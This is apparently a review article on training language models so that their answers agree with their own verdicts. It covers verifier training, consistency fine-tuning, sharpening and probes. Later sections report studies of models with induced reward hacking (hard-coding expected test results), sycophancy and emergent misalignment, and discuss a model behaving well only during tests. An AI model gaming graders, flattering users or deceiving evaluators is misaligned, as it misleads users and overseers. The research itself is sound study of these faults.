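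The validator's advantage over the generator can also depend on how one scores the generator. On instructions, Gemma-2-9B's validator had an AUROC of 78.4%, while its generator had 57.5% with raw scores and 78.2% with corrected scores. The generator can learn less from a validator that only matches it, so the rise to 85.1% probably came partly from the labels.

The frequency correction also doesn't settle which side should move. It would work just as well in a version of RankAlign that trained the validator to follow the generator's corrected order. With the correction, the validator would no longer learn to score "myocardial infarction" lower because the term is rare. Neither paper reports that experiment.

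## Does learning to check improve answering?

Training for agreement can't show whether skill passes from the validator to the generator, because it can make the two agree more even when both are wrong. A better test is to reward one for being correct and then measure the other. Chen and colleagues did this in February 2026 and found that models trained only to check their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them.

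### Training only one side

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One copy of each model learned only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions, both through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes outputs that score above the group's average more probable.

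The judging copy wrote solutions with its current weights, and a program compared their final answers with the known answers. The copy then read a problem with one of these solutions and earned a reward if it judged the solution correctly. Each batch held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that accepted every solution would be correct half the time. The judging copy never earned a reward for solving a problem.

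The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens per problem, trained to solve | Tokens per problem, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

A model trained to check could match one trained to solve simply because neither improved much, and these averages leave out the untrained models. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) lists untrained scores on five of the six benchmarks, averaging 15.5%, 29.8% and 41.2% from the smallest model to the largest. On the same five, the models trained to check averaged 25.7%, 34.1% and 43.8%. The smallest model clearly improved. The other two gains are small enough that they could come from the test settings, since Chen and colleagues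 sampled at a lower temperature.

The 7B model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to recognise when a solution was going wrong and wrote fewer unnecessary checks. But training to solve may also have made the other model's reasoning longer, and the averages don't include the untrained models' lengths.

A further test supports their explanation. GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. The model trained to check solutions recovered much more often than the untrained model, while the one trained to solve problems recovered only slightly more often.

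Practice at solving problems may explain part of the result. A validator that writes out its reasoning can judge a solution by solving the problem again, so rewarding correct verdicts also partly rewards correct solving. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of learning a skill specific to checking.

In the other direction, little skill passed from solving to checking. The next table adds the copies trained to check to the earlier comparison, which measured how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions:

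| Model | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

However, at 7B parameters, training to solve helped almost as much as training to check, so the asymmetry is clear only for the smaller models on this test.

The asymmetry also appears when the 1.5B model judges its own answers. Letting the model's verdicts influence a majority vote among 32 answers raised accuracy on three of four benchmarks by 1.2 to 3.4 points for the copy trained to check. For the copy trained to solve, it lowered accuracy on two benchmarks and left the other two almost unchanged.

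Learning to check doesn't necessarily improve answering. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* proves that a model that scores answers by how much training has raised their probability can become a reliable verifier while the probability of right answers grows by no more than a constant factor. If a right answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, a tenfold increase may rank it above the wrong ones, but the model will still almost never write it. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Chen and colleagues' validators, which write verdicts instead of scoring by probability, but it suggests that learning to check is more likely to improve answering on problems the generator can already sometimes solve.

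### Combining the two kinds of training

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of training one model on both tasks. One mixed solving and checking in every step, as earlier researchers had done. Another trained the model to check for 400 steps and then to solve for 600. The last alternated, with a phase of checking after every few steps of solving. These are the average accuracies in percent, with the single-task results for comparison:

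| Model | Solving only | Checking only | Mixed in every step | Checking, then solving | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating between training to solve and training to check beat training only to solve at every model size, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. For the 3B model, training only to check did just as well as alternating. The researchers acknowledge that checking takes extra computation, that they chose the schedule by hand, and that they tested only mathematics and fairly small models.

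### One reward for the answer and the verdict

FABSVer puts the solution and the verdict in a single output and gives them a joint reward. For properly formatted outputs, the reward makes the contrast with consistency fine-tuning easy to see:

| Answer and verdict | Agreement filter | FABSVer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | Keeps | 1 |
| Right, rejected | Discards | 0.5 |
| Wrong, rejected | Discards | 0.25 |
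| Wrong, accepted | Keeps | 0 |

The agreement filter keeps answers that the validator accepts, whether they are right or wrong. When training uses a correctness label, a wrong answer that the validator accepts gets the lowest reward and becomes less probable. There is also some reward when the validator correctly rejects a wrong answer.

Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct. This earned more and more reward as the answers improved, and it required no ability to detect errors. Once the answers stopped improving quickly, the models could earn more only by rejecting their wrong answers, and they began to do so. An agreement score would already have been close to perfect in the early phase, so it would have given the models no incentive to improve further.

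Pan, Bao and colleagues compared FABSVer with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answers, using Qwen2.5 base models. The scores are percentages, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows what FABSVer's model would have scored by giving the same verdict every time, choosing the better one for each benchmark:

| Model | Right answers, answer-only training | Right answers, FABSVer | Correct verdicts, answer-only training | Correct verdicts, FABSVer | Correct verdicts, constant verdict |
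|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 79.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 77.0 | 73.1 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 73.7 | 68.1 |

After answer-only training, the share of correct verdicts was only slightly higher than the share of right answers, as it would be for a model that accepts almost everything. FABSVer's verdicts are about 4 to 6 points more accurate than a constant verdict. They improve far more on those from answer-only training, but a model could achieve most of that improvement just by learning to say "incorrect" on hard benchmarks.

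FABSVer's gain in correct answers is also modest, and part of it comes from a separate change to training. Training normally penalises a model for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy, but FABSVer periodically replaces that copy with the current model. Without these replacements, it beat answer-only training by 0.8 to 1.6 points. The answer-only figures also came from an earlier study, not a matched run.

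*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by training both models on programming problems with eight outputs per problem. The baseline wrote eight solutions, while the jointly trained model wrote four and made four comparisons between pairs of them. Test cases determined which solutions were correct. Although the jointly trained model practised half as many solutions, its first attempt was correct more often, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. This is good evidence that learning to check can improve answering, though it comes from one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

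Even with correctness labels, joint training could fail in two ways. The validator scored each solution on a scale from wrong to right, and it could drift towards giving everything a middling score. Singh and colleagues therefore rewarded only scores close to the true label. If training included pairs in which both solutions were wrong, the generator could also collapse into writing empty programs, which are easy to reject. They therefore used only pairs with at least one right solution.

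*V1* also found that training a model to check its current solutions worked better than training it to check solutions it had written beforehand, presumably because a model's typical mistakes change as it learns.

### Proofs, where the label is also a judgment

A program can compare a final answer with the known one, but it can't grade an ordinary written proof that way. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that DeepSeek trained to grade such proofs. Mathematicians provided the labels by scoring proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The closer the validator's score was to theirs, the higher its reward.

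A validator could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score, even if the errors it reported weren't there. The researchers trained another model to judge whether the reported errors were real. When these judgments were added to the reward, the average quality of the validator's criticism, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

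They then started the generator from the validator's weights. It had to write a proof and assess it, because they had noticed that a generator would declare its proofs correct even when the separate validator easily found flaws. For a properly formatted output, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is the validator's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the generator calls perfect earns 0. If the generator accurately describes the same proof as worthless, it earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

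With a large search at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. In that search, the same model wrote the proofs and checked each one 64 times. The paper doesn't compare it with a generator trained without the self-assessment reward, so these results don't show how much that reward contributed.

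NVIDIA's *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward but removed the part for self-assessment, changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. One of NVIDIA's three models was trained this way, and the combined system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Rewarding self-assessment is therefore not necessary for a result at that level, though the NVIDIA and DeepSeek systems differ too much to show whether it helps.

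Their data also show how training a model to write proofs affected its checking. The researchers had models judge 300 selected proofs, and a proof passed only if all eight of a model's verdicts were favourable. The original model passed 31.6% of the wrong proofs and rejected 22.8% of the right ones. After training on proof writing, it passed only 12.4% of the wrong ones but rejected 64.2% of the right ones. It had become stricter, which helps in a long search but doesn't by itself mean it had become more accurate.

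A validator can also learn more from a known solution than from a right-or-wrong mark. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) builds on the observation that a model often can't find the flaw in an attempt on its own but can when it also sees the reference solution. It therefore trains the validator, working without the solution, to imitate the version that sees it, with an extra reward for correct verdicts. A generator then uses the validator's criticism to revise its answer, so better checking can help even if the generator gains no skill through shared weights.

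### When agreement is the only signal

DeepSeek's labels gradually came to depend on the models themselves, and in the last two rounds of training an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians. The procedure had the validator examine each proof many times and labelled the proof correct if no examination found an error that was confirmed on review. Shao and colleagues report that these labels matched expert judgment well. But the procedure still labels a flawed proof correct if the validator misses the error every time, and such a proof would also pass an agreement filter.

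Such errors occurred in tests of NVIDIA's system. One proof got full marks in all 24 verdicts from three related models, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. Both the system's own validators and a jury of models from other companies gave its IMO proofs a total of about 32 points, two more than the official result. The whole difference came from two proofs that the official graders gave one point each.

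Other tasks have no reliable labels. Open-ended writing has no single right answer, nobody has checked the answers to many factual questions, and a response may meet only some of a request's requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) studied the last case using instructions that a program could check, but used the program only for testing. During training, the model judged its own responses against a list of requirements and earned a reward for each one it accepted. Over 400 steps, its reward rose while its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, which the paper attributes to a validator that had learned to accept almost anything.

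Labelled examples for the validator, combined with a penalty for accepting doubtful items, prevented the collapse and brought accuracy to 77.0%. Using a separate, stronger model as the validator brought it to 85.0%. The original consistency fine-tuning has some protection against this failure because it also prompts the generator for wrong answers, which the validator has to reject.

Agreement among many answers to the same question is a more robust signal. The TTRL method rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its samples give. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CoVerRL* that about 95% of these rewards were correct at first but only about 80% later, as the model's answers became more uniform and wrong majority answers became entrenched. Their method, also called CoVerRL, trains the model as a validator to accept the majority answer and reject the rarest one, then drops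 questions on which most verdicts reject the majority answer. It used no correctness labels, and its first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than TTRL's.

It may seem odd that a validator trained on majority votes can learn to overrule them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation of why wrong labels often do little harm. One update combines the effects of hundreds of questions, and what the model learns about any one question comes mostly from the others. Suppose that each correctness label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. A reward $r$ of 0 or 1 then has the expected value

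$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ disappears when training subtracts the group's average, so the expected update is smaller but points the same way. With 30% of the labels flipped, the update is 40% as large as it would be with none flipped.

This works only if the errors on different questions are unrelated. When the researchers flipped about 20% of the labels at random, the expected update still pointed in the same direction as the true one. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, based on response length, the cosine between the two directions fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When the rule flipped 31% of the labels, the cosine was negative. Errors from majority votes behaved like random flips in all five models they tested. The errors of a validator that is too lenient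 on every question would be more like those from the common rule, which fits the collapse that Dash and colleagues saw.

True labels still gave better results over a whole training run. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote labels had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 23.7 points, and true labels had raised it by 26.2. The gap was larger for the accuracy of the model's most common answer among 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels. Training on majority votes mostly made the model give its usual answer more consistently, while training on true labels more often changed that answer when it was wrong.

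## Does the trained agreement show better knowledge or only matched behaviour?

Training on majority votes mostly makes a model repeat its usual answers, right or wrong, and consistency fine-tuning could work the same way. When GV-consistency rises, the model may have gained correct beliefs or begun to express knowledge it already had. The rise may also reflect only matched behaviour, where the model's answers and verdicts agree more often but are not correct more often.

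### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results on four tests:

| Test | New correct beliefs | Better expression | Matched behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out questions | Rises | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Questions that both sides got wrong | Some become right | Few become right | Stay wrong |
| A third way of asking | Answers improve | Answers improve | No benefit |
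| Internal representations | Rank right answers higher than before | Same ranking, but outputs move closer to it | Same ranking, and outputs get no closer to it |

The answer can differ between arithmetic and trivia, and so can the meaning of a gain in held-out accuracy. A model that has learned a better way to subtract will get new subtraction problems right. But practice on one trivia question rarely teaches the answer to another, so a gain on new trivia more likely comes from the model better expressing what it already knew.

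The second test uses questions on which the generator gave a wrong answer and the validator accepted it. It requires repeated samples of each question, because an answer can change from wrong to right by chance. If the generator gets a question right 30% of the time, a sample taken before training will be wrong and one taken afterwards right 21% of the time, even if training changed nothing.

A third way to question the model is to use a prompt format that the training didn't use. For 7+8, one could ask whether seven apples and eight pears will fill a box that holds 15 pieces of fruit. A model that has only learned to match its answers with its true-or-false verdicts should do no better on this question than it did before the training.

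The last test uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. The probe can settle cases that the second test leaves open. If a model starts to correctly answer a question that its generator and validator both used to get wrong, it may have learned something new, or its internal activity may have already favoured the right answer before the fine-tuning.

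Li and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't report the other three tests. On new trivia questions, writing styles and harmful topics, they measured only agreement, so the higher consistency there doesn't show whether the model's answers improved.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but rarely states

A model can express its knowledge better only if it has knowledge that it fails to express. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such knowledge. For each question, they paired every right answer with every plausible wrong one. They defined how well a model "knows" a fact, according to a given score, as the share of these pairs in which the score ranks the right answer higher.

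The researchers compared a probe's score from inside the model with three scores from outside it: the generator's probability for an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the validator's probability of "True". They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the right answer if it was missing.

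The probe ordered more pairs correctly than any outside score did, for every model and every kind of question. Its advantage over the best outside score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best outside score was always the validator's, which supports the idea that a generator can gain from its own validator. However, the probe's advantage also means that some knowledge shows up in neither the generator's scores nor the validator's.

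One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma confused the two:

| Answer | Right? | Generator's probability | Validator's probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 76.1% | 94.1% | 2.4% |
| BMW Group | No | 0.1% | 98.0% | 6.5% |
| Volvo | Yes | 1.2% | 92.6% | 8.0% |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0% | 98.0% | 46.5% |

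When two more wrong answers were included, the generator ordered three of the eight pairs correctly, the validator five and the probe all eight. Consistency fine-tuning would probably make this case worse. Gemma usually answers "BMW" and almost always accepts it, so a simple agreement filter would keep the mistake as training data, even though the model's internal activity favours Volvo Buses.

Some knowledge was even harder to reach. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. On 9%, the model never wrote the right answer, so a filter couldn't select it, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one once the researchers added it. Some of these cases could be luck, especially if the model wrote only a few different wrong answers.

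The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised that to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the samples, the probe's choice would have been right 32.0% of the time. So the probe missed most of its potential improvement because the generator never proposed the right answer.

Part of the probe's advantage may come from practice at the task, since it trained on labelled answers to other questions of the same four kinds, while the outside scores had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test out of the training data, so the probe can't simply have memorised the answers. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because sampling and labelling so many answers is expensive.

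### How accuracy can rise without new facts

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that training a model only on its own outputs can't create information the model didn't already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this limit in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and propose that such training can still make the existing information easier to use.

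Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of samples and divides the other 60% evenly among six wrong answers. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on the question from 40% to 100%, even though it has learned no new fact. But if the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 40%, the same training lowers accuracy from 30% to zero.

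Huang and colleagues call this process *sharpening*: training moves probability towards the responses that the model itself scores highest. For a prompt $x$, a perfectly sharpened model would give

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is a score that comes from the model alone. In most of their work, this score is the log-probability of the whole response.

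Without consistency training, a model may not give its most probable response, because software builds a response one token at a time, and picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely response. Suppose the first token is "A" with a probability of 60% and "B" with 40%. If three equally likely endings can follow "A" but only one can follow "B", each response that starts with "A" has a probability of 20% and the one that starts with "B" has 40%. Picking the most likely first token leads to "A" and misses the most probable response. In the worst case, finding the most probable response is computationally intractable, although computing the probability of any given response is easy.

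The researchers sharpened a model by sampling 50 responses to each prompt and fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring one. The baseline was the original model's accuracy when it generated the most likely token at each step. Phi-3.5-Mini improved by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on grade-school mathematics, and Mistral-7B improved by 9% on competition mathematics. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run.

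The score doesn't always favour better answers. When the researchers used it only to select among samples, without training, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew. One reason was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to which answer was right. Another was that short responses have higher probabilities, so the selection favoured answers that left out the reasoning.

The theory also shows why rare answers are a problem. The number of samples this kind of training needs grows in proportion to the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the original model gives its best response. If $p$ is one in a million, the model needs about a million samples to produce that response once. This fits the finding that some answers never appeared in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning that explores unusual responses can do better in theory, but consistency fine-tuning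 only samples responses and filters them.

Huang and colleagues note that the score can be the model's judgement of its own response, although they didn't test this. The agreement filter is then a kind of sharpening with a yes-or-no score. One important difference is that their theory uses a fixed score from the original model, whereas consistency fine-tuning also trains the validator, which then judges the answers in the next round. If the validator becomes too lenient, the next round moves the generator towards whatever the validator accepts.

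Training on its own outputs may also give a model new beliefs, if it works them out from what it already knows. For example, a generator trained on sums that the validator confirmed by its own calculation might learn to solve sums it previously got wrong. The accuracy gains on arithmetic are compatible with this, but they could also come from sharpening. Only a probe, or the test on questions that both the generator and the validator got wrong, could distinguish these explanations.

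### Evidence for matched behaviour

Better expression of knowledge can't explain why accuracy sometimes fell as agreement rose. On plan arithmetic, the generator lost nearly all its accuracy gain between the first and third rounds, while consistency rose to 97%. On TriviaQA, RankAlign nearly tripled the correlation between Gemma's generator and validator scores, but the correct answers fell in the generator's ranking.

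In the first round of plan arithmetic, the validator was already 97% accurate, and the generator's accuracy rose by 19 points. This would be expected if the generator had begun to produce answers that the validator could already recognise as correct. On this task, training therefore probably helped the generator express existing knowledge at first, and later only made the generator and validator agree more often.

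Training can also make the generator and validator agree more by pulling the more accurate one towards the other, which damages knowledge it had expressed correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that earlier alignment methods, including their own, risk suppressing correct responses, such as rare terms.

### Consistency training on models with known faults

Agreement can strengthen bad habits as well as false beliefs. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters known faults, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven consistency methods. In the five methods that generate training data, the faulty model answered new prompts and then trained on its own answers. The researchers compared how often the fault appeared before and after:

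| Fault | What the faulty model does | Runs in which training reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves in many areas after training on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in grading, such as by hard-coding the expected test results | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem | 25% |

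Consistency training therefore usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, usually increased sycophancy, and had no clear effect on spurious correlations.

The effect on reward hacking depends heavily on the method. The two methods that don't generate data train a model to respond to a prompt with a biasing cue as it would without the cue. They reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs, while the other five methods reduced it in only about 53% of runs, a figure calculated from the reported percentages. But models trained with the first two methods averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, so their reward hacking may have fallen partly because they had lost much of their ability.

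Two of the seven methods come closest to generator–validator filtering:

- **Multi-View Consistency** has the model answer each prompt directly, with step-by-step reasoning and in a structured data format. It keeps the direct answer only if an outside model, GPT-4o mini, judges that it means the same as at least one of the others. This is an agreement filter, but it compares answers with answers.
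- **Self-Rewarding** has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5. It then puts the score in front of the answer and trains on both, whatever the score. This resembles the variant of consistency fine-tuning that labels pairs without discarding any.

Africa and Mani did not test the generator–validator filter itself, which could behave differently.

### Does selection cause the change?

Africa and Mani prove when selecting outputs by a score will make a fault more common. Let a model write $k$ independent answers to a prompt, and keep the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Define

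$$\eta(s) = P(\text{answer is faulty} \mid \text{score} = s).$$

If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and increasing $k$ can't reduce that likelihood. If $\eta$ never rises, the opposite holds. This follows because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection favours whatever is more common at high scores.

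For example, suppose a validator accepts half of a model's answers, and 40% of the accepted answers are faulty but only 20% of the rejected ones. A random answer is faulty 30% of the time. If the model generates two answers, the validator accepts at least one 75% of the time. Selecting an accepted answer whenever there is one therefore gives a faulty answer $0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 35\%$ of the time. With four answers, this rises to almost 39%. Selection helps only if accepted answers are faulty less often than rejected ones, just as the agreement filter helps only if the validator accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

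In the experiments, however, selection explained little of the reduction in reward hacking. The chance that an answer was faulty usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Using one answer per prompt, which rules out selection, reduced reward hacking about as much as choosing among several.

Africa and Mani tried a plain form of self-training, in which the model wrote one answer to each prompt and trained on it without any scoring or filtering. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, but by an average of only 0.8 points. They conclude that training on self-generated answers, even unselected ones, explains much of the reduction in these faults. They attribute it to a shift in the overall distribution of answers but say a complete causal explanation is still missing.

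This doesn't contradict the earlier result that unfiltered self-training has no effect on average at the first update, because that result assumes the model samples its outputs, and here it always picked the most likely token.

Sycophancy followed a different pattern. Plain self-training lowered it by 0.7 points, while picking the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its answer raised it by 7.8. Multi-View Consistency, the method most like an agreement filter, also differed significantly from plain self-training. The researchers infer that the increase comes from scoring, selecting or refining the answers.

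They suspect the faults differ because one is more stable than the other. When models of two sizes answered the same prompts, their answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. A habit that takes the same form in every answer will pass a test of agreement, and a false belief that appears in every format probably will too.

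The effect also depends on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier researchers had used consistency training to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that the models in that earlier work usually gave sound answers to neutral prompts, so training spread this behaviour, whereas their own models were already sycophantic. In the largest models, which they tested only once per setting, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased.

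Training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, as measured by the StrongREJECT test. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, and the average went from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who checked only for the four faults would have missed this change.

### The case for training consistency anyway

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should optimise consistency despite such risks. Many failures become visible only when someone compares several outputs. For example, a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until the same model gives the opposite answer to a user with the opposite opinion. The researchers doubt that more ordinary training examples will fix such failures.

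They also hope that training on some consistency rules will teach models to respect others, just as training on a limited set of instructions taught models to follow instructions in general. They place generator–validator consistency among methods that use agreement to try to improve answers, with the verdicts as the training signal. By that standard, matched behaviour alone would count as a failure, even if the model never contradicted itself again.

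One practical objection to consistency training is that it only shifts the difficulty to defining which outputs are consistent. One reply is that recognising a contradiction is much easier than writing the correct response, and that language models can do much of the checking. This answers the objection well, but recognising a contradiction doesn't show which output should change.

Another objection is that a model might satisfy the rule in a useless way, such as by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict anything. For this reason, Pres and colleagues combine consistency with training on correct answers, for example by maximising

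$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ rewards correct answers from labelled data, $\phi$ is again their consistency score, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. For the sum 7+8, answering "15" and accepting it earns the same $\phi$ as answering "16" and accepting it. A labelled example breaks the tie in favour of "15".

This truth-based term helps on unlabelled questions only if what the model learns from labelled ones carries over to them. Pres and colleagues also suggest penalising a model for drifting too far from its original version. This can keep the model from collapsing into useless answers, but it can't replace labels, because a model that started out wrong can stay close to its original version and remain wrong.

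They concede that consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks that require flexibility, and they leave it to future experiments to measure how much. They think some loss of accuracy could be acceptable in high-stakes uses if the model's explanations reliably match its behaviour. They also address the objection that larger models have often made hand-designed structure unnecessary, replying that consistency training constrains only a model's outputs and leaves its architecture as flexible as before.

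The remaining objections that Pres and colleagues discuss concern safety. If people judge whether a model's explanations fit its behaviour, training may reward explanations that merely sound convincing, so they recommend using human feedback sparingly. Strong pressure to be consistent everywhere might also lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it detect tests and behave well only during them. They reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report such a plan, and that deception becomes harder to sustain as the number of checks grows. The first reply assumes that training produces honest descriptions, which agreement alone can't establish, so they still call for separate tests for deception.

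### What agreement reveals about a model's beliefs

If a model repeatedly answers "15" to one prompt and accepts "15" as correct in another, we can predict that it will respond the same way to those prompts again. Before consistency fine-tuning, this agreement is also some evidence of a settled belief, because ordinary training didn't force the two responses to match.

Training a model to agree with itself makes its agreement weaker evidence that it has a settled view, meaning that its internal activity clearly favours one answer. Suppose that before training, the model agrees with itself on 90% of the questions where it has a settled view and on 50% of the others. Seeing agreement then multiplies the odds of a settled view by 1.8. If training raises the two rates to 97% and 90%, agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.08. The trained model contradicts itself less often, but its agreement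 is almost no evidence of a settled view.

When a model rejects its own answer, the user knows that something is wrong. If training teaches the validator to accept the mistake, the user loses that warning and the answer is no better.

Agreement can't show that the model holds the belief its words express. Rodriguez and colleagues note that even if the model has a consistent belief, the prompts may not bring it out. For example, when Gemma was asked about the Volvo B58, the generator and validator both favoured BMW over Volvo, while the probe favoured Volvo Buses.

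A probe shows that information about the right answer is present in the model's internal activity, but not that the model uses it when it answers. Whether unused information counts as a belief depends partly on what the observer wants to know. BMW is the better prediction of what the model will say, but the probe is more informative about what better training might bring out.

Gekhman and colleagues add that knowing a fact may require knowing related ones. A model that names Paris as the capital of France should also place Paris in France. Neither their measure nor GV-consistency tests for this. A model that has learned to answer "Volvo Buses" and to accept that answer might still describe the B58 as a car engine when asked what it is.
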